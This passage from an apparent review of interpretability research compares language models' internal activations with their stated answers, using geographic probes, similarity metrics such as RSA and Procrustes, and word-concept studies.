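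Later work shows that the shape of a probe's map depends heavily on its training targets. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, used the same landmarks with a Llama-3 model but trained the probe on three-dimensional positions. The probe produced a globe instead of a flat map, with an average error of 535 miles measured straight through the Earth. One set of hidden states can evidently yield either shape, so neither is the model's own.

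### Whether the model uses these coordinates

A probe score can't show whether the model uses the coordinates, so Gurnee and Tegmark also examined individual neurons, the units inside each layer that read from the hidden state and write back to it. They looked for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. Some of these responded strongly to a place's location or a work's release date, although no one had trained them on coordinates or dates.

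The researchers then intervened on a few neurons. They gave the smallest Llama-2 model the name of a song, film or book and said its creator wrote it "in 19", leaving the year unfinished. They then set one "time neuron" to a range of values. For all three works, changing the value could change the decade the model predicted. They compared this neuron with nine others chosen at random from the same layer.

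The test for space was less direct. Gurnee and Tegmark held one "space neuron" at zero while the model processed Wikipedia text, and listed the passages where its predictions worsened most. One passage described Mount Etna as among the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, and the model became worse at predicting the word "Europe". When they held another space neuron at zero, many of the most affected passages were about climate types.

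This is reasonable evidence that the model uses information about location to predict words, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the same information when someone asks how far Madrid is from Berlin. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the hidden states and check what distance the model then gives, much as they have done for number comparisons.

### How much the names give away

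A place name can reveal where a place is, even to someone who has never heard of it. About a quarter of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and even fragments of spelling can hint at a location because they differ between languages. A probe could therefore score well from clues in the name alone.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far this goes. Garg cut every name into fragments of two to four characters, counted them, and trained predictors on the counts alone, with no language model involved. The predictors had the same training and test places as the original probes. Garg calls the resulting $R^2$ the floor, and works out what share of the remaining distance to a perfect score the published probes cover:

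$$\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

| Dataset | Floor from spelling | Probe, 7B / 70B model | Share of the gap covered, 7B / 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 46% / 58% |
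| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 75% / 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 21% / 54% |

Spelling accounts for about two thirds of the world map's raw score, but the hidden states also contain a good deal of information about location that the names don't.

The evidence that models have a map of New York City is weak, because fragments of the place names predict location about as well as the models' activations do. Garg first repeated the original experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model and obtained an $R^2$ of 0.218, against a published 0.219, so a difference in method can't explain this result. Name fragments, such as boroughs and numbers, reach 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The smaller model's score is below that interval and the larger model's is inside it. The improvement with size could mean that large enough models might come to have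 detailed maps of single cities, as Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested, but it could equally mean that larger models preserve more of what is written in the name. Gurnee and Tegmark's own test with held-out boroughs also weakens the case for a map, since the errors there (0.43 to 0.47) were close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The shares are approximate. Garg had to assume that a perfect score was possible, which makes them too low, but a better predictor might extract more from the spelling, which would lower them. The table shows where comparing maps is worthwhile. If a model's answers about New York landmarks disagreed with a probe's map of them, the probe's map would be weak evidence.

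A spelling floor doesn't answer every objection. As a different control, Liétard and colleagues trained the same probes on shuffled coordinates to check whether they could memorise arbitrary locations. The probes did clearly better on the real coordinates. But a small neural-network probe located cities better from Word2Vec vectors than from any of the newer models they tried, and Word2Vec learns only which words tend to appear near which others. Nearby towns are mentioned in the same articles, so a probe may be able to recover their positions from hidden states even if the model has never computed a distance.

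### What instruction tuning does to the internal map

Gurnee and Tegmark studied base models, but most people who ask a model for distances use an instruction-tuned one. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille tested both kinds on the 1,000 most populous municipalities in France. They asked the models for coordinates. Separately, they trained linear probes on the final-layer hidden states for 100 of the municipalities and tested the probes on the other 900.

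Tuning often weakened the geography that a linear probe could decode. The base Llama models gave clearly better probe maps than their tuned versions, but the Mistral and Qwen models showed no significant difference, except for the first version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. Decoupes and Guille suggest two possible reasons for the loss. Tuning may have removed some geographical information to make room for conversational skill, or it may have kept the information in a form that a linear probe can't decode. They did not try non-linear probes, which could help distinguish the two.

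This complicates the idea that tuning changes what a model says but not its internal organisation. It also means that a judged map from a tuned Llama should not be compared with an internal map from its base version, even though small base models often failed to produce coordinates in a usable format.

Decoupes and Guille's probes did considerably better when the town's name appeared in a question about its location than when it stood alone, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had found that asking for the location made almost no difference. The results may differ because Decoupes and Guille read only the final layer, which feeds directly into the choice of the next word. An internal map can still depend on the question almost as a judged map does.

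### Correlating two tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the distance matrices of the two maps. For each map, we list the distances between all pairs of items, in the same order, and compute the correlation between the two lists.

In a simple example, four towns lie on a straight road at 0, 1, 2 and 3 km. Two models place them correctly in their hidden states but give different wrong answers. The first reports every distance $d$ as $\log_2(1+d)$, which compresses the long ones. The second gets the first three towns right but places the last at 0.5 km.

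| Pair | Internal map (km) | First model's answer | Second model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A–C | 2 | 1.58 | 2 |
| A–D | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B–C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B–D | 2 | 1.58 | 0.5 |
| C–D | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend rank correlations, which use only the order of the distances, because it is usually unclear how a distance in one kind of data should translate into a distance in another. The best known is Spearman's, which replaces each distance with its rank and correlates the ranks. When many distances are tied, Nili and colleagues prefer Kendall's tau-a.

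For the first model the Spearman correlation is exactly 1. It depends only on the order of the distances, which the model's answers preserve, so it is unaffected by the road shrinking from 3 km to 2 km. The answers don't fit on a straight road, since the three stretches still add up to 3 km. The Pearson correlation, which uses the distances themselves, is only slightly lower, at 0.995.

For the second model, the Pearson correlation falls to about −0.35 and the Spearman correlation to −0.43, even though only one of the four towns, D, has moved. Town D is in three of the six pairs, and all three of those distances are wrong. Someone who saw only the correlations would wrongly conclude that the answers and the hidden states are unrelated.

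A single misplaced town affects the coefficient more when the list is short, and can make it look as if the whole map has broken down. On a list of fifty cities, each city is in only 49 of the 1,225 pairs, or 4%, so misplacing one badly would hardly change the coefficient.

### Laying one map over the other

A Procrustes comparison works with positions. It slides, rotates and if necessary flips one map until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures what is left over. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the positions on the two maps, both centred on their averages, it looks for the rotation or reflection $R$ and the scale $s$ that minimise

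$$\|X - s\,Y R\|^2$$

Some versions fix $s$ at 1, so a difference in size counts as disagreement. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, contrast Procrustes with fitting an unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch and slant. A coordinate probe fits an unrestricted map. If a continent were squeezed to half its width, an unrestricted fit would still give a perfect score but Procrustes would not, so Procrustes is the better test of the map's shape.

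A Procrustes comparison leaves an error for each item, which gives some idea of where two maps differ, but the fit spreads one item's error across the others. Fitting the second model's four towns to the internal map without rescaling moves them all 0.625 km along the road. The three correct towns then appear to be wrong by 0.625 km each, and D appears to be wrong by 1.875 km instead of its real 2.5 km.

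Rotating one map onto the other requires both to have the same number of dimensions, so researchers have to reduce the hidden states' dimensions or pad the smaller map with zeros. With only fifty cities in a space of thousands of dimensions, there are so many possible rotations that one will fit quite well by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that Procrustes scores rise as the number of dimensions grows relative to the number of items, even when the two sets of vectors are unrelated.

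### Comparing neighbours

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of an item's $k$ closest items on one map that are also among its $k$ closest on the other. It does not measure whether the maps agree about more distant items. Gröger and colleagues prove that the overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ items, so with fifty cities and five neighbours, unrelated maps would agree on about 10% on average.

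The first model's compressed road leaves every town's neighbours unchanged. In the second model's answers, D becomes the nearest town to both A and B, so A and B get new neighbours even though neither has moved.

Overlap and RSA can lead to opposite conclusions. Wu and Khosla simulated twenty points in five clusters. When they rearranged the clusters but kept each one intact, the ordinary RSA score was only 0.14, while a version that counted just the closest pairs gave 1.00. When they left the clusters in place and shuffled the points inside them, ordinary RSA gave 0.93 and the closest-pairs version gave −0.16. The first case would resemble a model whose map has the right layout within each country but puts the countries in the wrong places, and the second would resemble one whose map has the continents right but mixes up the cities within each country.

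Wu and Khosla found something like the second case when they compared real language models with one another. On ordinary web text, the average score was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 over the closest pairs. Some of the drop may come from the narrower range of distances, which lowers most correlations. Gröger and colleagues found significant agreement between networks trained on images and networks trained on text about which items are neighbours, but not about how far away the neighbours are.

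### What counts as a high or a low score

A coefficient means little unless we know what chance would produce. To find out, researchers shuffle the labels on one map many times and count how often the shuffled score matches the real one. They can't use the usual tables of significance because the pairs in a distance matrix are not independent. Four towns can be labelled in 24 ways, and two of these, the right order and its mirror image, give the first model a perfect correlation, so a score of 1 would turn up by chance one time in twelve. Nili and colleagues put the bare minimum for this test at seven items, and their software requires twenty.

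Chance also raises the score when someone compares a judged map with all 80 layers of a large model and reports the best match. That score will be higher than if they had tried one layer, even if the maps are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues propose correcting for this by also taking the best of the 80 scores for every shuffled map.

The noise ceiling is the score that a perfect account of the data would get, given how noisy the data are. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that it lies below 1 because people differ and measurements vary, so even the true group geometry would not predict every person's distances. Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for it. For the upper bound, they correlate each person's distances with the average of everyone's, which slightly overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that person. For the lower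 bound, they leave that person out of the average.

With a language model, repeated rounds of questions can take the place of people. If any two rounds correlate at 0.64 and their noise is independent, a flawless internal map would correlate with a single round at only 0.8, the square root of 0.64. A score of 0.75 would then be close to the best possible, but if the ceiling were 0.98, the same score would leave a real disagreement to explain.

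The ceiling reflects only the noise present in the repetitions. Decoupes and Guille had their models pick the most probable token at every step, so asking again would normally give the same answer, and the ceiling would be 1 even if a different wording would have produced a different map. To include noise from wording, researchers have to vary the wording between repetitions.

### Finding the town that moved

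These scores don't identify which towns are responsible for a disagreement. In the four-town example, leaving out one town at a time is a simple way to find out. Without D, the correlation between the second model's answers and the internal map is 1. Leaving out any other town lowers the Pearson correlation further, to between −0.65 and −0.87. A reader couldn't infer this from the single figure of −0.35, because many quite different errors could have produced it.

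Knowing which items are misplaced does not by itself explain the error. Decoupes and Guille plotted the coordinates that one tuned Mistral model gave for French towns, and the towns in Brittany appeared far too far east. The error was greatest at the region's western tip and shrank towards the Greenwich meridian, because the model was leaving out the minus sign that marks a longitude as west. This shifts Brest, at about 4.5° west, by roughly 660 km, but a town at 1° west by only about 150 km. A correlation over all 1,000 towns would have been somewhat lower, but it would not have shown whether the model had dropped a minus sign or had a mistaken idea of where Brittany is.

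## What models report when only their answers are studied

The Mistral model that dropped minus signs misplaced Brittany when researchers asked it for coordinates. It might have placed Brittany correctly if they had asked which of two towns lies further west. A model may therefore have more than one behavioural geometry, depending on the question. Researchers can check this by asking about the same items in several ways and comparing the resulting maps, without recording hidden states.

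### Several maps of the same 93 cities

Bhandari and colleagues made such maps in 2023 with a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They had it complete sentences such as "The distance in kilometers between Albany, New York and Dallas, Texas is" for 93 American cities, and turned the answers into a map with multidimensional scaling (MDS). To score the map, they fitted it to the true coordinates of 92 cities and measured how far the remaining city landed from its true location. They repeated this for every city.

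They also tried less direct methods. They had the model continue phrases such as "Albany, New York is near" hundreds of times, counted how often it named each city, and treated the most frequently named cities as the closest.

| Source of the distances | Average error (km) |
|---|---|
| True distances | 190 |
| Distances the model stated | 347 |
| Cities it named after "near" | 751 |
| Cities it named after "close to" | 782 |
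| How often two cities appear together in web text | 1,237 |
| Cities it named after "and" | 1,360 |
| Cities it named after "far from" | 1,383 |
| Random distances | 1,440 |

The model's stated distances correlated at 0.92 with the true distances and produced by far the best of its maps. Anyone who saw only the "far from" map would have concluded that the model contained almost no information about American geography.

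The maps were poor partly because the counts were sparse and contained little information about many pairs. Almost any distant city is also a sensible continuation of "far from", so even a model with a perfect map of the United States would do badly on that task. Some of the 347 km error comes from the procedure, which gives an error of 190 km even with the true distances. One likely reason is that Bhandari and colleagues fitted a flat map directly to latitudes and longitudes, although a degree of longitude covers less ground in the north of the country than in the south.

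Small changes in wording also affected the model's answers. When the researchers gave the same model three worked examples and asked for the "geo-coordinates" of cities around the world, its average error was 1,069 km. When they asked for the "latitude and longitude", it was 1,634 km. Without the examples, the average error was lower for "latitude and longitude" (386 km against 864 km), but the model gave a usable answer for only 31% of the cities, compared with 89% for "geo-coordinates". It may have answered only for the cities it could locate most accurately.

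### Land or water

In August 2025 a blogger asked a large number of models whether each point on a regular, worldwide grid of latitudes and longitudes was over land or water. The blogger asked about each point separately and mapped the results, shading each point by the probability the model assigned to "Land" compared with "Water".

The smallest Qwen model answered "Land" for every location. A version with 7 billion parameters produced smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are, and the best large models produced recognisable coastlines. The smoothness suggests that the smaller models were not just recalling individual places, which would have given specks of land around big cities. Further training could also damage the map, as a Qwen model tuned for programming did much worse than the general version.

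One objection is that this tests how fluent a model is with latitude and longitude. Someone who can draw a decent outline of Africa from memory may not know whether 12° south, 20° east is on land. A bad map is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, even though a good one is strong evidence of geographical knowledge. When another user had GPT-4 draw countries by writing simple graphics code, the drawings seemed to show more knowledge of where things are than its answers about coordinates did.

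Comparing the errors in the answers would be more informative than comparing their quality. One of the larger Qwen models made Australia far too big. If it also drew Australia too big when asked for an outline, both answers would probably depend on the same stored information.

### Countries, provinces and cities

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) gave 14 models the coordinates of a city and asked which city it was. The models named the right country 59% to 97% of the time, the right province or state 26% to 73%, and the right city only 1% to 23%. The city scores slightly understate the models' ability, because naming a neighbouring town counts as wrong. Even so, a map based on these models' answers could look excellent for countries but be nearly useless for the towns within one country. The models included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

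Truong and colleagues also tested whether the models had memorised pairs of coordinates and places. They shifted the coordinates at random, typically by up to a kilometre, and accuracy barely changed. This is limited evidence against memorisation, because a kilometre rarely takes a point across a border, and city accuracy was too low to fall much. A second test gave stronger evidence. When given a city's name and one of its coordinates, the models got the other to within a tenth of a degree (at most about 11 km) only 8% of the time. A model that had memorised a geographical database would have done far better.

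To answer a question about the distance between two cities, a model needs both information about where they are and the ability to calculate. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% at calculating distances from coordinates but could rarely name the city at a given location. When Truong and colleagues trained a Qwen model further on their benchmark, it got better at calculation and slightly worse at questions about real places. A wrong distance from Madrid to Berlin could therefore come from bad arithmetic, but arithmetic errors would be unlikely to shift Madrid's distances from every other city in a way that fits a single wrong location.

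The models also answered that Toronto is north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because Canada is north of the United States, but Portland is almost two degrees further north. The students in San Diego made a similar error when they thought Reno was to the north-east. When Truong and colleagues put both cities' coordinates in the question, accuracy on such questions rose from 70% to 100%, although the whole set had only 22 questions.

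The researchers supplied the coordinates, so this doesn't show that the models had already learned them. A more revealing test would be to ask a model for the two cities' latitudes, and then ask separately which city is further north. If it got the latitudes right and the direction wrong, its answers would contradict each other.

Repeating a question cannot remove a systematic error. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked two models 100 times each for the location of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck. Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers varied by only about 20 metres but averaged 316 metres too far north. GPT-4o's answers were much more scattered, yet their average was closer, at 214 metres too far north. Abbasi and colleagues suspect that better-known landmarks north of the column pulled the answers towards them. But Gemini did better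 when they asked which Austrian state each of 840 points was in, answering correctly 86% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-4o.

### Thirty concepts and three tasks

The distance between two cities has a correct value, which should help keep a model's answers consistent, but the similarity between a hammer and a lizard has none. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) used three tasks to map 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians.

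In the feature task, people listed the properties of each thing, and others checked which things had which properties. Things that shared many properties counted as similar. In the triplet task, people chose which of two things was closer in meaning to a third. In the rating task, people rated all 435 pairs from 1 to 7. The features came from Dutch-speaking Belgians, while the triplet choices and ratings came from US workers who answered in English.

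Suresh and colleagues compared the resulting maps using a squared Procrustes correlation, which measures the share of variation in one map's distances that the other map accounts for. The human maps agreed closely, with values of 0.96 between features and triplets, 0.84 between features and ratings, and 0.72 between triplets and ratings.

GPT-3 then did the same tasks. Its feature and triplet maps resembled the human ones fairly well, but its rating map did not.

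| GPT-3's map | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3's maps also agreed less with one another. The maps from features and triplets matched at 0.72, but the map from ratings explained less than half of the variance in either of the others. Suresh and colleagues concluded that people have a common conceptual core that they use in many tasks, while a language model may not, because its representation of a word depends on the surrounding text. When they let some of the models reason step by step before answering, the maps became more like the human ones, but only some of the models became more consistent across tasks.

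GPT-3 may instead have a single arrangement of the concepts but be bad at using a seven-point scale, which would explain the results at least as well. Its feature and triplet maps agreed as closely as the human triplet and rating maps did, at 0.72 in both cases. Its rating map agreed less closely with the other two, and was also by far the worst match for the human maps.

The comparison also favours people in one respect, because each human map combines many people's answers, which averages out individual errors. Different groups did the three tasks, and one person who did all three might be less consistent. On the other hand, the differences in language and country should have made the human maps less alike, so their agreement is still impressive. The choice of concepts probably helped both people and models, since a respondent could score fairly well by doing little more than separating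 tools from reptiles.

Even the feature task involved two different kinds of answer. GPT-3's lists contained 580 distinct properties and linked them to the concepts in 786 cases. When Suresh and colleagues asked it a yes-or-no question about every combination of concept and property, such as whether alligators are ectothermic, it answered yes 7,845 times. The properties a model lists are evidently a poor guide to the ones it will confirm. The map from the yes-or-no answers also matched the human maps better than the map from the lists alone.

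### Whether newer models are more consistent

GPT-3 is now an old model, and nobody appears to have repeated the three-task comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the GPT-3 result as showing that language models' concepts vary with the task.

Larger studies have mostly asked only one kind of question. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, asked two models 4.7 million times each which of three objects was the odd one out. They fitted a map to each model's choices and tested it on 48 objects for which they had collected every possible triplet. The map's predicted similarities correlated with the measured ones at 0.71 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 0.85 for Gemini Pro Vision, compared with 0.90 for people. *Uncovering the Computational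 Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports maps from 35,000 triplet judgements by each of 77 models. These studies show that one map can account for many of a model's answers to one kind of question, but they don't show that a different kind of question would produce the same map.

Modest changes in a prompt's wording sometimes make little difference to a model's answers. Sanders and colleagues had GPT-4o rate rocks using two prompts, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.92. Changing the answer format can matter more. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings of sentences agreed better with people's after the researchers revised the instructions to ask for a number and a brief justification.

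Sanders and colleagues also used their maps to predict how people performed another task, sorting rocks into categories. The map from GPT-4o's ratings explained about 89% of the variance, compared with 83.5% for a map from human ratings. A similar test could show whether a model's ratings predict how the model itself sorts the rocks. If they did, that would be good evidence that the same geometry underlies both its ratings and its sorting.

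*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) is the closest thing to a recent test of consistency across formats, and in it the models did better than people. It compares eight models with 72 people, using 15 emotions and 270 everyday situations that evoke them. In the first format, respondents imagined being in a situation and rated it on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was or how much effort it required. These ratings show indirectly which scales separate one emotion from another. In the second format, respondents ranked the scales by how strongly each one separates a given pair of emotions.

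The models' rankings agreed moderately with their ratings. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average correlation, at 0.55. The average for people was 0.06, which is not significantly different from zero.

This doesn't contradict Suresh and colleagues, because the second format asks for an explanation rather than another set of similarity judgements. People may judge situations consistently and still be bad at explaining what distinguishes the emotions in them. People's ratings also varied widely, with fewer than four ratings per situation on average, which could lower the correlation. A correlation of 0.55 also leaves plenty of disagreement between the best model's explanations and its ratings.

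The same experiments show that individual answers can change while the overall structure remains. When the researchers described the situations as happening to someone else, the models rated the unpleasant ones as less effortful and less aversive, but separated the emotions even more sharply. Telling the models to answer as people of different nationalities hardly affected the structure.

### Asking about a sentence or reading the probabilities

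Researchers with access to a model's next-token probabilities can read them directly instead of asking the model a question. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) illustrates the difference with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". Researchers can give a model those words and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is", or they can ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If the model could report its own predictions perfectly, the two methods would give the same result.

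Hu and Levy compared models' prompted answers with their word probabilities on six models, using tests of word prediction, plausibility and grammar. The probabilities nearly always gave the most accurate results. The two methods agreed less as the questions became less like predicting the next word. Prompted answers about grammar improved when a model chose the better of two sentences instead of judging each separately.

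Hu and Levy suggest that the probabilities reflect a model's competence and the prompted answers reflect its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models, arguing that people can correct a slip if they have more time, but more time would not help a model, so its errors show a lack of competence. Hu and Levy reply that models do correct some errors when they can write out their reasoning before answering. That reply has become stronger since 2023, because many models now routinely write out their reasoning first.

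Later work has weakened the case for always preferring probabilities. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, 2025) tested 21 open models and found that asking a model about grammar and reading its probabilities were both accurate. But a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than the answers of a second model with nearly identical knowledge would. A model can apparently answer correctly about grammar without using its own predictions.

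*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 recent models on 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in emphasis. For example, if someone asks who Phil gave a book to, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. Every model gave the better sentence a higher probability more often than chance. In the smaller models, comparing probabilities identified the better sentence more reliably than asking the model which was better. In three of the larger Gemma 4 models, asking worked much better, although for two of them this was true with only one of two similar prompts.

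Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise words unless someone asks them to, so both sentences are improbable and the difference between them is hard to detect. To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random strings of symbols, which models would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell for both methods, but proportionally more for probabilities.

Pasternak argues that neither method has to be the true measure of what a model knows about language. Probabilities may test something like a person's ability to produce sentences, and questions something like the ability to understand them. The maps of American cities are consistent with this view. Counting the cities that a model names after "near", which roughly estimates its probabilities, produced a much worse map than asking for distances.

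### Comparing answers with answers first

Suresh and colleagues also made a map from GPT-3's internal activations. This map explained 66% of the variance in the feature map, while the triplet map explained 72%. GPT-3's activations therefore matched its feature answers almost as well as its triplet answers did.

A study that collected only the ratings would have found a much larger gap between GPT-3's answers and its activations, since the ratings and the activations shared at most about half of their variance. Readers might have concluded that GPT-3 represented the concepts in one way and reported them in another. The feature map shows that GPT-3's answers to a different question are much closer to its activations.

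A gap between a model's answers and its activations means little until researchers know how much its answers to different kinds of question differ. Suppose a model gives almost the same answers when asked again for distances in kilometres, or for the nearer of two cities, but the maps built from these two sets of answers correlate at only 0.6. A correlation of 0.6 between the kilometre map and the activations would then be unremarkable. If the two maps instead correlated at 0.95, and each correlated with the activations at only 0.6, the wording of one question could not explain the gap. The same check applies to forced choices and free associations between words, and to similarity ratings of numbers.

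A model could still be dishonest even if its answers agreed closely across formats. If it were trying to mislead people about where Madrid is, it could give the same false location however they asked.

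## Words and concepts: a model's judgements set beside its own activations

Concepts, unlike cities, have no true distances against which to check a model's answers or its activations, so researchers have to compare the two directly. Schiekiera and colleagues did this for eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns and more than 17.5 million trials.

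### Two tasks and 5,000 nouns

In the forced-choice task, a model saw one noun and a list of 16 others, and had to pick the two most closely related to the first noun. The researchers divided the other 4,999 nouns into 313 such lists, so the model considered every noun alongside every other. In the free-association task, the model saw the noun alone and gave five single words. It did this 126 times for each noun, sampling tokens with some randomness, so both tasks produced about 630 responses per noun.

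In both tasks, two nouns count as similar if the model responds to them in similar ways, so "cat" and "dog" are close if it picks many of the same words for both. The model is never asked how similar two words are. The researchers gave less weight to words that a model picks for almost every noun.

They obtained the hidden states in four ways. One was to average over 50 ordinary web sentences containing the noun. Another was to ask "What is the meaning of the word", followed by the noun. The other two used the instructions for each task. They left the 16 candidates out of the forced-choice instructions, but this should not affect the noun's hidden state, because the list comes after the noun.

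The study then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare each model's hidden states with its answers and three other sources. FastText, like Word2Vec, gives each word one fixed vector, and BERT is an early language model. The correlations are averages over all models, layers and ways of obtaining hidden states.

| Compared with a model's hidden states | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
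| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Its own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Its own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

### Why free associations do so badly

Much of the gap between 0.43 and 0.18 probably arises because the free associations were highly repetitive, rather than because a model uses one arrangement of concepts to compare words and another to associate them. On average, a noun drew only about 22 different words, out of the roughly 18,600 that a typical model produced in total. Many pairs of nouns therefore have no associates in common and get a similarity of zero. For example, if a model listed no shared words for "teapot" and "curtain", or for "teapot" and "senator", both pairs would score zero, even if its hidden states put the first pair much closer together.

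Forced choice avoids this. Most lists of 16 random nouns contain nothing closely related to a teapot, but the model still has to pick two, so its picks also reflect weak relations. Each noun ends up with about 600 different picks from the same 5,000 words, and even unrelated nouns have dozens of picks in common.

Missing information lowers a correlation even if none of the answers are wrong. If the internal similarities follow a bell curve, and the answers correctly identify the closest 1% of pairs but score all the others zero, the correlation is only about 0.27.

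The nearest-neighbour results fit this explanation. Of the five nouns closest to a given noun in the hidden states, 20% were also among the five closest according to forced choice, and 18% according to free association. Chance would give 0.1%. The two tasks are almost equally good at finding a word's closest neighbours. With the 200 closest nouns, the overlap rose to 29% for forced choice but fell below 18% for free association. Schiekiera and colleagues also compressed the table of free associations to a few hundred dimensions, which lets different but related responses count as partly the same. This raised its correlation with the hidden states, but compressing the forced choices made little difference.

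How the question was asked therefore explains much of the difference between the tasks. Lists of associates contain no information about most pairs, so the difference doesn't mean that forced choice reveals what the model really thinks and free association hides it.

### What all the models have in common

Seven other models' hidden states predict a model's internal geometry far better than its own answers do, with a correlation of 0.74. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to learn about a particular model from its answers. However, the hidden states have an advantage, because the researchers read them all from the same texts and compared them in the same way. Schiekiera and colleagues report that forced choice reaches about 58% of the other models' alignment, which is the ratio of the two correlations. Measured by share of variance, it reaches about a third (0.18 against 0.55).

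They also tested whether a model's answers help predict its internal similarities once the other sources are included. They fitted a regression on pairs drawn from 80% of the nouns and tested it on pairs from the remaining 20%. FastText, BERT and the other models' hidden states together gave an average $R^2$ of 0.569. Adding the model's own answers raised it to 0.587, which is about 4% of the variance the other sources left unexplained. Almost all of the gain came from forced choice. The gain was much larger in some conditions, reaching 0.159 for a Gemma model with hidden states from ordinary sentences. But without mean-centring, the average gain from forced choice was only 0.004.

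Most of what a model's answers reveal about its hidden states is also true of the other models' hidden states, probably because they all learned from similar text. A strong match between a model's answers and its activations could just mean that both reflect how people use words.

The answers differ enough between models that a simple classifier could identify which of the eight had produced a noun's forced-choice similarities 99.96% of the time, compared with 58.7% for free association and 12.5% for guessing. But a model could be recognisable from habits that have little to do with meaning, such as a preference for words near the start of a list. The small gain in the regression is better evidence of how much a model's answers reveal about its own hidden states.

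### Which internal map to compare

The result also depends on what the model is reading when its hidden states are recorded. Forced choices correlated at 0.46 with hidden states from either set of task instructions, but at only 0.35 with those from ordinary sentences. The match was best about 30% of the way through the network for the instructions and the question about meaning, and about 72% of the way through for ordinary sentences. Across models, the correlation averaged over layers ranged from 0.55 for a Gemma model reading the forced-choice instructions to 0.08 for a Qwen model reading ordinary sentences. Someone who looked only at the Qwen result would have concluded that answers and activations were almost unrelated.

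The rest of the gap between 0.43 and a perfect match is hard to explain. Schiekiera and colleagues compared each behavioural map with the hidden states but not with the other behavioural map, so their correlations don't show whether one arrangement of concepts could explain both kinds of answer. The forced-choice task presented each noun with each candidate only once, so there is no estimate of how consistent the picks were or how high the correlation could have been. The hidden states also contain information that has no bearing on whether two words are related. Measurement error and the absence of a single belief are both still possible explanations. Dishonesty seems unlikely, since a model has no obvious reason to misreport which nouns go together.

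### Small models that know more than they answer

In larger models, answers and activations sometimes seem to match human judgements equally well. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on 2,539 sets of three words. For each set, at least 17 people had judged which of two words was closer in meaning to the third. The researchers asked the instruction-tuned models the same question. For every model, they also computed an internal choice, the word whose hidden state had the higher cosine similarity with the third word's. The scores below are the share of choices that matched the human majority, using the best layer for the activations.

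| Instruction-tuned model | Activations | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Individual people agreed with the majority 82% of the time. The smallest models' hidden states do nearly as well, but the models' answers are no better than guesses. Choosing the best layer raises the hidden states' score slightly, but with this many triplets, random variation in a score is only about one percentage point, which can't account for a gap of 36 points.

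This is good evidence that the gap comes from the models' limited ability to answer the question. The gap closes as models grow, and the order of the two words strongly affected the smaller Qwen models, as one would expect if they hadn't properly understood the task. Dishonesty is a poor explanation, because a model that could identify the right word but answered deceptively would usually give the other one and score well below 0.5.

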